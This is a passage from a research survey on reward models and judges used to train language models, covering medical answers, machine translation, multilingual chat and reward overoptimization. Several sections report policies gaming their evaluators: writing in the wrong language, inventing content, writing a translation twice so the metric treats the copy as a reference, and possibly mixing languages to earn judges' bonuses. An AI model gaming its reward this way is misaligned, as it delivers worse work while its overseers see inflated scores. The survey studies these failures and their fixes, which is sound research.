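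The difference in quality was tiny, however. On a measure of similarity to physicians' answers, the policy trained with the classifier scored 0.600, the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.591, and the one whose checker gave no useful signal scored 0.599. Nearly all the improvement over the untrained model therefore seems to have come from the reference answers and format rules, not from the faithfulness check.

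A faithfulness reward can still be useful alongside a correctness reward. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical policy rewarded only for correct final answers became more accurate but increasingly ignored the evidence it had retrieved. Adding a faithfulness reward raised the factual support rating from 2.82 to 4.55 and barely changed the correctness rating, which went from 4.38 to 4.35.

### What the true answers revealed

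Comparing the policies' outputs with the true answers on PubMedQA showed that the policies had often stopped answering the questions. The faithfulness score could not have shown this, because it measures only whether the statements in an answer are supported, not whether anything is missing. Nagori notes that a reference-free judge would rate the copied text as highly faithful.

The comparison has to be made answer by answer, because an evaluator's errors can cancel out in an average. In a test on solar-cell research, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) gave a judge the retrieved evidence but no reference answers. The judge estimated one system's accuracy at 52.2%, close to the true figure of 52.6%, but it accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones, which gives a J of only about 0.50.

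A small set of labelled questions is enough to catch a failure as severe as the one on PubMedQA. With 50 questions, a fall in accuracy from 0.51 to 0.21 would have a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 48 points, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples. Detecting a three-point loss the same way would take about 2,000 labelled questions, more than many specialist fields could supply.

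## Translation: scoring without reference translations

A source sentence contains everything a good translation should convey, so an evaluator that handles both languages can score the translation without a reference translation. Machine translation researchers have built such evaluators for years and call the task quality estimation.

### Two ways to score a translation

Most translation metrics need a reference translation written by a person. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF counts shared character sequences. COMET and BLEURT are neural models trained to predict human ratings, and they also take the reference as input. A quality estimation model is also trained on human ratings, often on a scale from 0 to 100, but it takes only the source sentence and the translation as input. It is a reward model trained on absolute ratings instead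 of preference pairs.

Models that score translations without a reference can be small. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a 2022 quality estimation model with 550 million parameters, on hard cases where it had to pick the translation that people had rated higher. CometKiwi did about as well as two much larger general models on German and better on Chinese.

Quality estimation models still need human ratings, but not necessarily in the language the policy is learning. Developers train these models on languages with many ratings and hope that they also score translations well in the policy's language.

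### Early gains and an early collapse

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, were among the first to use such a score as a reward. Their policy wrote eight translations of each sentence, the evaluator scored them, and the policy then trained on the highest-scoring one. (GRPO, by contrast, learns from all eight.)

The experiments imitated a low-resource setting by first training two models on only 200,000 sentence pairs, covering English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech in both directions. The models were Llama-2-7B and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. The reward stage used text without translations. The table gives average BLEURT scores against reference translations.

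| Policy | Before reward training | Evaluator's score as reward | Same reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

Llama gained about 11 points, compared with 2.7 for English paired with German and Chinese, where it had started from 2 million sentence pairs. NLLB lost 18 points while its reward kept rising.

He et al. detected the problem by plotting the reward against BLEURT during training, then read the translations to find the cause. In one Chinese–English example, the evaluator scored a correct translation of a heading about drinking whisky at 2.84, a version that added five invented rules for drinking at 5.60, and a translation into the wrong language, German, at 4.58. Such errors were rare at first but could increase sharply late in training.

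To fix this, a program checked each translation's language and its length relative to the source. If either was wrong, the translation got a penalty so large that the policy never trained on it. With this check, NLLB gained more than 6 points instead of losing 18.

Testing with COMET alone would have suggested that training had worked in the run where BLEURT fell by 18 points. COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6 in that run, even though it compares translations with references. It is closely related to the evaluator used in training, and He and colleagues suspect that both fail to detect translations into the wrong language.

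Professional translators rated the trained Llama model's translations as good as or better than the earlier ones in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Nobody made the same check for Ukrainian or Czech, so the evidence for the larger gains in those languages comes only from automatic metrics.

### The same reward with GRPO

Evaluators have improved since then, but the old failure still occurs. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual model, on scores from MetricX, a leading quality estimation model from Google. They tested it on 1,414 language directions, many involving low-resource languages. In the table, spBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many languages.

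| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – |

Training with MetricX as the only reward ruined the model. Adding a language check got the model to write in the right language, but it added content that wasn't in the source. The third component, word alignment, matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. It penalizes unmatched source words, which suggest an omission, and unmatched translated words, which suggest an addition.

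In a preliminary run, a much smaller model learned to exploit MetricX by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched.

Human annotators also preferred the translations of the model trained with the full reward. For English–Kannada, they preferred the trained model's translations in 51% of cases and the original model's in 10%. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%. The benefit of word alignment is less certain than the spBLEU scores suggest, because xCOMET, a learned metric, gave a slightly higher score to the version without it (71.9 to 71.3) and the annotators didn't compare those two versions.

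Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used GRPO to train two sizes of NLLB by having them translate about 1,000 English sentences into 13 languages. The reward was the average of CometKiwi's score and a measure of how similar in meaning the source and translation were. The larger model's score on chrF++, a variant of chrF, rose in every language, by amounts ranging from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese.

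Excluding Traditional Chinese, which NLLB confuses with Simplified Chinese, the languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more (a correlation of +0.67 across 12 languages). The paper says the opposite, that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest, which would benefit low-resource languages. Swahili had the highest starting score and gained 2.30 points, while Yoruba, with one of the lowest, barely improved and got slightly worse on COMET. Scores in different scripts are hard to compare, so these figures are only weak evidence of a general pattern.

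Many of the gains may also be too small for readers to notice. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages. They preferred the trained model's translations in Traditional Chinese by 68% to 8%, but had no significant preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish.

Tibetan translation improved at first, but in a longer run it collapsed to a chrF++ score below 2. The translations in each group were by then receiving nearly identical scores, so dividing by the standard deviation of those scores, as the original GRPO does, turned meaningless differences into large updates. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but choosing when to stop required reference translations.

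Google has used quality estimation in a released product. Its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes open translation models trained on rewards from MetricX and several other evaluators. Professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, and the largest model outperformed its Gemma 3 base model in seven of them. Its error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi and from 5.2 to 4.2 for English–Swahili. For Japanese–English it rose from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names. The report doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the earlier supervised training, which also used synthetic translations selected by MetricX.

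### A translation model in disguise

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that these failures follow from the definition of a reference-free metric. A translation model can score any pair of source sentence x and translation y, and it translates by searching for the y with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also scores x and y, so for every source sentence there is some translation that it scores highest. A policy that maximizes the metric will move towards that translation, including any mistakes it contains.

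The metric Prism-src scores a translation based on the probability that a translation model assigns to it. This can favour a wrong translation. For example, the German word "Kater" can mean a tomcat or a hangover. Prism-src gave −1.6 to a correct translation saying that a man had quite a hangover, and a better score of −0.4 to an incorrect one saying that he had a powerful cat.

Deutsch and colleagues then searched for the translations that each metric scored highest and used them in place of human references. The more closely a system's output resembled these translations, the higher the metric scored that system, with average correlations of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. They conclude that the metric in effect compares every system's output with the translation it scores highest, and penalizes a system that translates better than that. The correlations alone don't prove this,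 since the output of good systems would also resemble a reasonably good translation.

COMET-QE was less biased than Prism-src against human translations, probably because it was trained on human ratings. But the translations it scored highest were often only average by reference-based metrics.

*Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion. It used a larger version of Prism to rank the systems in a translation competition. The model's own translations were about average or worse among those systems, but it correctly ranked 88% of the 885 pairs of systems that people had found significantly different. BLEU, which had references, correctly ranked 87%. The model also didn't consistently favour systems whose translations resembled its own.

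The two findings are compatible. An evaluator can be quite good at ranking the translations that systems actually produce, even if the one it would score highest among all possible translations is poor. Suppose an evaluator's highest-scoring translation is correct for 60% of sentences, while a policy translates 70% correctly and usually produces at least one good version in eight attempts. If the evaluator picks a good version from the eight for 80% of sentences, training can raise the policy's accuracy towards 80%. This is above the evaluator's 60% because the policy rarely produces the bad translations that the evaluator would score even higher.

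A policy can therefore outperform its evaluator if it already writes good translations sometimes and the evaluator scores them above the policy's other attempts. The results from He et al. fit the first condition, since larger models gained more from the reward and a model without broad earlier training gained nothing.

The advantage lasts only while the policy doesn't produce the very bad translations that the evaluator scores highly. Once these appear, training makes them more common, as happened with the translations into the wrong language. Language and length checks remove some of them, but no simple program would catch the powerful cat example.

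*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) rewards a translation for agreeing with the policy's other translations of the same sentence, so it needs no outside reference. The best version reached an average COMET score of 0.748, compared with 0.714 when the policy graded its own translations and 0.638 with random rewards. This reward can filter out occasional mistakes, but it would reinforce a mistake that the policy makes most of the time.

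### African languages

An evaluator can rank a policy's translations only if it has learned the language they are in. Agrawal and colleagues' initial model had no Gujarati in its training data. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with human ratings for translations into Gujarati, but 0.89 for translations from Gujarati into English. The target language seems to matter most, which is a problem for people who need translations into languages with little training data.

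Quality estimation for African languages long had to rely on ratings of translations in other languages. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) introduced an evaluator built on a language model trained on a lot of African-language text, but the ratings used to train the evaluator covered only non-African languages. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 ratings for 13 African languages and trained a new evaluator on these together with non-African ratings.

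The table shows how well four evaluators ranked translations into five of these languages without references. A rank correlation of 1 means the evaluator's ranking matches the order of the human ratings, and 0 means no relationship. The prompt for Gemini, a general language model, included five rated examples.

| Language | MetricX-24 | AfriCOMET | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
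| Hausa | 0.436 | 0.388 | 0.428 | 0.401 |
| Yoruba | 0.405 | 0.424 | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| Luo | 0.329 | 0.644 | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Wolof | 0.291 | 0.407 | 0.689 | 0.743 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.292 | 0.134 | 0.237 | 0.481 |

Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, was missing from both SSA-COMET's training ratings and the text used to train its underlying model. SSA-COMET averaged 0.62 on the nine tested languages that were in both. AfriCOMET, which had the text but no African ratings, still averaged 0.51 on those nine. Missing ratings therefore seem to do less harm than missing text, though only one language lacked both.

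General language models did better than SSA-COMET on Emakhuwa, but they had five rated Emakhuwa examples and SSA-COMET had none. Li and colleagues found that the general models did much worse without examples, so a few expert ratings can help them. Models that judge chat in small languages have the same weakness.

As with the tests of judges in finance and dietetics, the correlations probably overstate how useful the evaluators would be in training, because the test translations came from up to six systems of very different quality rather than from one policy. People also disagree about close cases. The two Hausa raters' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.476, so an evaluator could hardly do much better for Hausa.

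None of the GRPO experiments described here used an evaluator trained on African ratings. Swahili improved in all three studies that included it, but it is among the better-resourced African languages. Yoruba's gain of 0.12 points may be closer to the gain a smaller language could get from a general evaluator. He and colleagues also warn that language identification programs, which serve as a safeguard, are unreliable for languages with very little text. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which tests the translation of scientific texts, reports chrF alongside SSA-COMET because a large gap between the two scores can reveal fluent text in the wrong language.

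A project can spend its money on ratings or translations. Li and colleagues paid about $590 for 3,300 ratings and $700 for 1,500 translated sentences, or roughly 18 cents per rating and 47 cents per sentence. The project can use ratings to train an evaluator, which can then score any amount of new text. *MERIT* (2026), which deals with translation between Chinese and low-resource languages, trains its evaluator with GRPO, rewarding it when its score is within ten points of an expert's.

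It may still be better to buy translations first. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trained the smaller NLLB model directly on human translations of the same 1,000 or so sentences. In ten of the 13 languages, including Yoruba and Swahili, three passes through these translations raised the model's chrF++ score more than training with the quality estimation reward did. At Li and colleagues' rates, the translations would cost less than $500 per language.

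## Chat in lower-resource languages: judges that know the language poorly

An evaluator grading chat replies in Hindi or Norwegian has no source text to compare them with, as it would for translations, so it needs its own knowledge of the language to understand each reply, judge its content and notice unnatural phrasing. Most language models learn from far more English than any other language, and they are often worse at other languages than the people who will use the policy.

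### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that judges surprisingly gave higher marks in languages they read poorly. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts each with a better and a worse answer, and professional translations of it into 22 other languages. Because the content is the same in all 23 languages, an unbiased evaluator should score it the same in each.

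Four general models acting as judges scored answers from 1 to 5, averaging 3.20 in Italian, 3.25 in English and 3.71 in Hindi. Four reward models showed a similar pattern, with English scored lowest. The smaller a language's share of web pages, the higher the reward models tended to score it (rank correlation −0.81). Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also scored lower-resource languages higher, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest and lowest. However, the collection classes all 23 languages as high- or medium-resource, so the results may not apply to a language such as Yoruba.

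Reward models are usually tested on how accurately they rank pairs of answers. This test cannot detect the bias, because adding the same bonus to both answers doesn't change their order. The four reward models averaged 83 to 91% accuracy. But with the same score threshold for every language, one of them accepted 23% of the safety answers in English and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian. For a prompt asking why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

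Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability each reward model's underlying language model assigned to the whole answer. Languages with less probable answers got higher scores (a correlation of +0.81). The language still helped to predict the score after they accounted for uncertainty, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Within a single language, however, three of the four reward models tended to give less probable chat answers lower scores.

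Missed mistakes may also have contributed, because Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answer in each pair. An evaluator that misses a flaw in Hindi will score a bad answer too high, but this shouldn't raise its score for a good one. Two of their other results fit this explanation. Reward scores were about a fifth less spread out in Hindi, Persian and Turkish than in English. One reward model picked the better chat answer 97% of the time in English but only 56% in Hebrew, which is close to guessing, although another reached 97% in Hebrew.

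### When a bonus for one language affects training

GRPO cancels a bonus only if every answer in the group receives it. If the policy answers the same prompt in different languages, a bonus for one language goes to only some of the answers and isn't cancelled. Suppose an unbiased judge would give four answers the scores below, and the real judge adds 0.5 points to any answer in Hindi.

| Answer | Unbiased score | Advantage without bonus | Advantage if all are in Hindi | Advantage if only D is in Hindi |
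|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| B | 3.2 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| D | 2.8 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.08 |

In the last column, training reinforces the worst answer and discourages the second best. It also makes replies in Hindi more likely, even if the user wrote in English. Zhou and colleagues warn that policies could learn to raise their reward by switching languages, but they didn't train a policy to test this. In their data the prompt and answer were always in the same language, so the size of the bonus for a Hindi reply to an English question is unknown.

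Policies switch languages when the reward allows it, as the translation models trained on quality scores did. Small changes to the reward can also shift the mix of languages. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) trained models to suit bilingual users, using either a graded reward or a pass-or-fail one. The graded reward led to fewer replies in a single language and more that mixed two, though about as many replies were acceptable with either reward.

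The bonus also matters when developers compare scores across prompts. If they train further on every answer that scores above a fixed threshold, they will keep too many poor answers in the favoured languages and discard good ones in English. Some algorithms subtract the average score of a whole batch of prompts instead of the average for each prompt, which gives every answer to a Hindi prompt the same extra advantage. This mostly adds noise, because the policy cannot make all its answers to a prompt more likely at once, and the effects of the extra advantage cancel out over many steps.

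Subtracting each language's average bonus reduced the reward models' gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points on average. Some of the gap remained because the spread of scores differs between languages and because evaluators misjudge particular answers in particular languages.

The correction also requires software that can tell which language an answer is in. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English. Judged by the lower English pass mark, 75% of the mixed texts passed, compared with 50% of texts in either language alone. A policy could learn during training to raise its pass rate by mixing languages in the same way.

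### Reward models trained on English preferences

A reward model trained on English preferences might be good enough if it only has to rank answers within one language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), an early test, used reward models from one language to train policies that write summaries and hold conversations in another. The resulting policies were sometimes better than those trained with a reward model in their own language, according to both human and model judges.

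Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. In all four languages, the English-trained models were more accurate on average than the models trained in that language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

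Much of the advantage came from reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the correct answer depends little on the language. On ordinary Chinese chat, one English-trained model picked the better answer only 54.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for its Chinese-trained counterpart. The other models were trained on translated data, so the experiment shows that English originals can be better than machine translations, but it doesn't compare them with preferences collected from native speakers.

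The English-trained reward models also worked in training. Hong and colleagues used them to choose the best and worst of four answers from a Qwen policy, then trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. The policy improved in all four languages and did at least as well as with a reward model trained in the same language, though only a language model judged the results.

A later experiment produced modest gains. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had EuroLLM-9B write 64 answers to each prompt in English and six other European languages. A reward model trained on English preferences scored the answers, and EuroLLM-9B was trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to one about two standard deviations below the average score. One judge preferred the trained model in 53.8 to 58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, and a second judge in 51.1 to 56.9%. The second judge's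 lower figures are probably more reliable, because the first judge belongs to the same Qwen family as the reward model and may share its preferences.

On tests with known answers, the trained policy's scores changed by −1.3 to +1.2 points. Supervised training on machine-translated answers instead lowered the same model's scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning which of two answers is better is less sensitive to translation errors than learning to copy a translated answer.

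Most of this evidence comes from widely used languages. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages, and proposed showing the evaluator a few relevant examples. Such examples also helped general models judge translations into African languages.

### What an English reference answer adds

A judge that reads Telugu poorly may still grade a Telugu answer well if it can compare that answer with a correct one in English. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to grade this way, with the question and answer in one of six languages and the rubric and reference answer in English.

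They tested it on 500 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o had written an answer meant to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and people had checked the answers and their translations. The table shows how well the judges' scores agreed with the intended scores, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Judge | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
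|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the language, no reference | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Trained in the language, English reference | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Trained only in English | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The English reference raised agreement by 0.06 to 0.09 in every language. A translated reference was tested only in French, where it did slightly worse than the English one (0.73 compared with 0.75). A developer who already has English reference answers can therefore use them for other languages without paying for translation.

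The judge still made mistakes when it had the reference. On hard reasoning questions, it sometimes ignored the reference and solved the problem itself, and its solutions were often wrong in the lower-resource languages. When its scores were wrong, they were usually too high. About 20% of the Telugu examples were also too long for the judge to read in full, because it splits Telugu words into many small pieces.

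The test answers were artificial, so Doddapaneni and colleagues also had native speakers score ordinary answers from three language models. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42 in Bengali, 0.53 in Hindi, 0.74 in Telugu and 0.78 in Urdu. The native speakers agreed with one another only moderately, which makes the lower figures harder to interpret.

Training the judge only in English worked badly for Hindi and Urdu, in contrast to Hong and colleagues' results, possibly because their reward models only had to rank two answers, while this judge had to give the right score on a five-point scale. The judge's agreement of 0.08 in Hindi probably wasn't caused by poor knowledge of the language, since the same judge reached 0.61 in Bengali, which has less text online. Training in any one of the six other languages gave an average agreement of 0.68 to 0.71 across all six, so a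 developer may not need training data in the exact language the policy will use.

### A policy that writes better than its judge

A judge model can understand an answer in a language it can't write naturally. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested whether such a judge would make a policy's Norwegian less natural. They started with NorMistral 11B, which had been trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, and trained it further on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to respond to users. No comparable collection written by Norwegian speakers was available.

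They then compared two ways to continue training. In the first, the policy wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt, and Mistral Nemo 12B scored each from 1 to 10. They gave this judge a human-written English answer and instructions that covered correctness, style, safety and length but did not make fluency a goal. In the second, they trained the policy to copy machine translations of the English answers.

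Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two policies and Mistral Nemo, the judge, on 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the policy trained with the judge won 67.5% of comparisons against the one trained on translations and 91.8% against the judge. Both policies were very fluent, and about a third of the comparisons between them were ties.

The policy could write better than its judge because it learned only from its own answers, which were already in good Norwegian. A judge that doesn't detect clumsy phrasing won't favour it. A policy that learns by copying translations also picks up the translator's mistakes. For example, one answer from the second policy used "på en natt i mai", a literal version of "on a night in May", where a Norwegian would leave out the preposition.

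The result held for eight different judges. On an automatic fluency scale from 0 to 100, the judges' own Norwegian scored between 39.0 and 84.2, but the policies they trained all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

Training preserved the fluency the policy already had. The fluency score rose from 87.5 to about 93 early in one run, but only because the policy stopped answering in English. After the English conversations, it had often replied in English to short prompts such as "Beskriv Eurovision" ("Describe Eurovision"). The judge's instructions capped English replies to Norwegian prompts at 2 points out of 10, and within 50 steps the policy always answered in Norwegian. A penalty this large can outweigh the smaller language bonuses that Zhou and colleagues measured, if the judge applies it reliably.

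The method may not work for much smaller languages. All eight judges scored well on a Norwegian reading test (86 to 92%), and the policy was trained on plenty of native text. The native speakers rated only fluency, so the evidence that the answers became more helpful comes from a model judge. Even a little translated text reduced fluency. When Samuel and colleagues machine-translated the 1,000 opening conversations into Norwegian, the final fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0.

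### Judges trained on native speakers' ratings

A developer who wants to reward natural-sounding language directly needs a judge that can recognize it. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 81,014 ratings from native speakers of 47 language varieties, including Hindi written in Latin letters and several kinds of Spanish. Native speakers translated prompt templates and filled in local details. One template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a particular country.

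Language models wrote two answers to each of 6,423 prompts. At least three native speakers rated both answers from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone (how well the answer fits regional expressions and customs) and local factual accuracy. The raters' agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Untrained judges did much worse. Whitehouse and colleagues converted each judge's ratings into a verdict that the first answer was better than, worse than or equal to the second. When Qwen3-4B rated one answer at a time, its verdicts matched the human ones 40.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Showing it both answers together raised this to 57.1%, and larger models improved by similar amounts.

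They then trained judges with GRPO. A judge earned one point for each rating that matched the human one, half a point for each that was one step off, and another point for ranking the two answers correctly. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 60.0% and the larger Llama 4 Scout's from 56.3% to 62.6%. The trained Qwen3-4B judge was 82.1% accurate in Turkish but only 37.9% accurate in Bangladeshi Bengali. Training Qwen3-4B on the English ratings alone made it worse than no training.

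This small judge then supplied the reward for a policy built on the same Qwen3-4B model. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The judge rated them in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average rating across all its pairs. Three other judges compared the trained policy with the original in all 47 varieties, and native speakers did so in ten.

| Who compared the answers | Language varieties | Preferred trained policy | Preferred original | Average gain in rating |
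|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | +0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5% | 21.9% | +0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | +1.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | +0.86 |
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | +0.36 |

The native speakers confirmed that the policy had improved, but by less than half as much as measured with the Llama judge on the same ten varieties. They preferred the original answer in more than a third of comparisons, while the judge picked it in fewer than a tenth. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges reward an exaggerated version of native style.

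All ten varieties were relatively high-resource. In Bangladeshi Bengali, the judge supplying the reward was barely better than guessing, and the only evidence of improvement comes from other language models.

### Local facts

Whitehouse and colleagues left local factual accuracy out of the policy experiment because their judges assessed it poorly. In one prompt that calls for such accuracy, the user asks what a guest might do to help a host family prepare for a national holiday and what each task symbolizes. The 4-billion-parameter judge did worse on local factual accuracy than on the other three qualities. Training it on the ratings for that quality barely helped, and training it on all four together made its results worse. A judge can learn from ratings what native speakers consider polite, but it is unlikely to learn the customs of a festival that was missing from its earlier training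 data. The judges of finance questions had the same problem when they couldn't answer the questions themselves.

Leaving out a score that is often wrong was sensible, but it meant the policy earned rewards for sounding local even when its answers were incorrect. An invented custom described in natural, friendly Hindi could have scored well. The final comparisons also left out factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether training made the answers less accurate. Medical policies trained on rubrics did become less accurate when their rewards gave little weight to correctness.

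A developer can reasonably use a judge to score the qualities on which it agrees with native speakers, but should have people check a sample of factual answers before and after training. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving the judge search tools or retrieved documents. An English reference answer would also help, but for many questions about local life nobody has written one.

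## Research plans and stories: correcting the evaluator with few expert judgements

A developer can recalibrate an evaluator with about a hundred labelled answers, but recalibration can't teach it to recognise a good story or a sound research plan. For that, experts have to judge some of the policy's answers, and the developer has to decide how many answers to pay them to judge, and which ones.

### Where true quality peaks

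In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can train on an imperfect evaluator before its answers get worse. Human ratings cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels comparing pairs of answers. They then trained a policy on a small model's scores and used the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

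For reinforcement learning, the results followed the formula

true reward = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the policy's distance from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable each of the trained policy's answers has become since the start of training. The starting policy has a distance of 0 and a true reward of 0. The number α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the evaluator's errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed.

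The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero. This happens at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the true reward equals βd. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.72.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Stopping slightly after the peak loses little of the gain. At d = 4, the KL divergence is more than twice its value at the peak, but the policy keeps 90% of its best gain. With a better evaluator, the peak occurs at a larger d. If β fell to 0.4, the peak would be at d = 4.48, with a true reward of 1.79.

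A developer can also use an evaluator without training the policy, by having the policy write n answers and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. True reward then follows d × (α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

Two of their other findings matter when labels are scarce. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and going through the same data four times didn't help. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the peak.

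### What later work changed

Training methods that learn directly from preference pairs also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

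Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons should keep the policy close to its starting point. In tests with 600 to 300,000 noise-free comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gain. (The tests selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.) If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

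This weakens the case for buying a very large set of labels, which is fairly good news for anyone who can't afford one. The proof also assumes that someone picks the pairs before learning anything about the answers' quality, so comparisons chosen during training might do better.

Gao and colleagues had already estimated the benefit of fresh comparisons. Suppose the developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round, the true reward becomes d × (α − β ln d + β ln k). In the example above, four rounds would quadruple the peak, from 1.36 to 5.44.

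Experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gave less favorable results. They ran for four rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, instead of only the latest, gave the best results. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer, because a policy carried over from an earlier round often failed to recover from overoptimization in that round.

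### Training with an expert on call

A comparison shows only which answer is better. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether experts could correct an evaluator with fewer judgements if they also wrote down their reasons. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. The evaluator in each task was the same model as the policy, prompted to grade.

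The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. It wrote a detailed critique of an answer and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The first version of the method corrects the evaluator by changing its prompt:

1. The policy writes new answers, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. A strong model reads ten of the graded answers, along with the evaluator's own attempts at grading them, and writes a rubric for the evaluator. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the three rubrics whose scores best track the expert's go into use together.
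3. The policy trains on the evaluator's scores for 50 steps.
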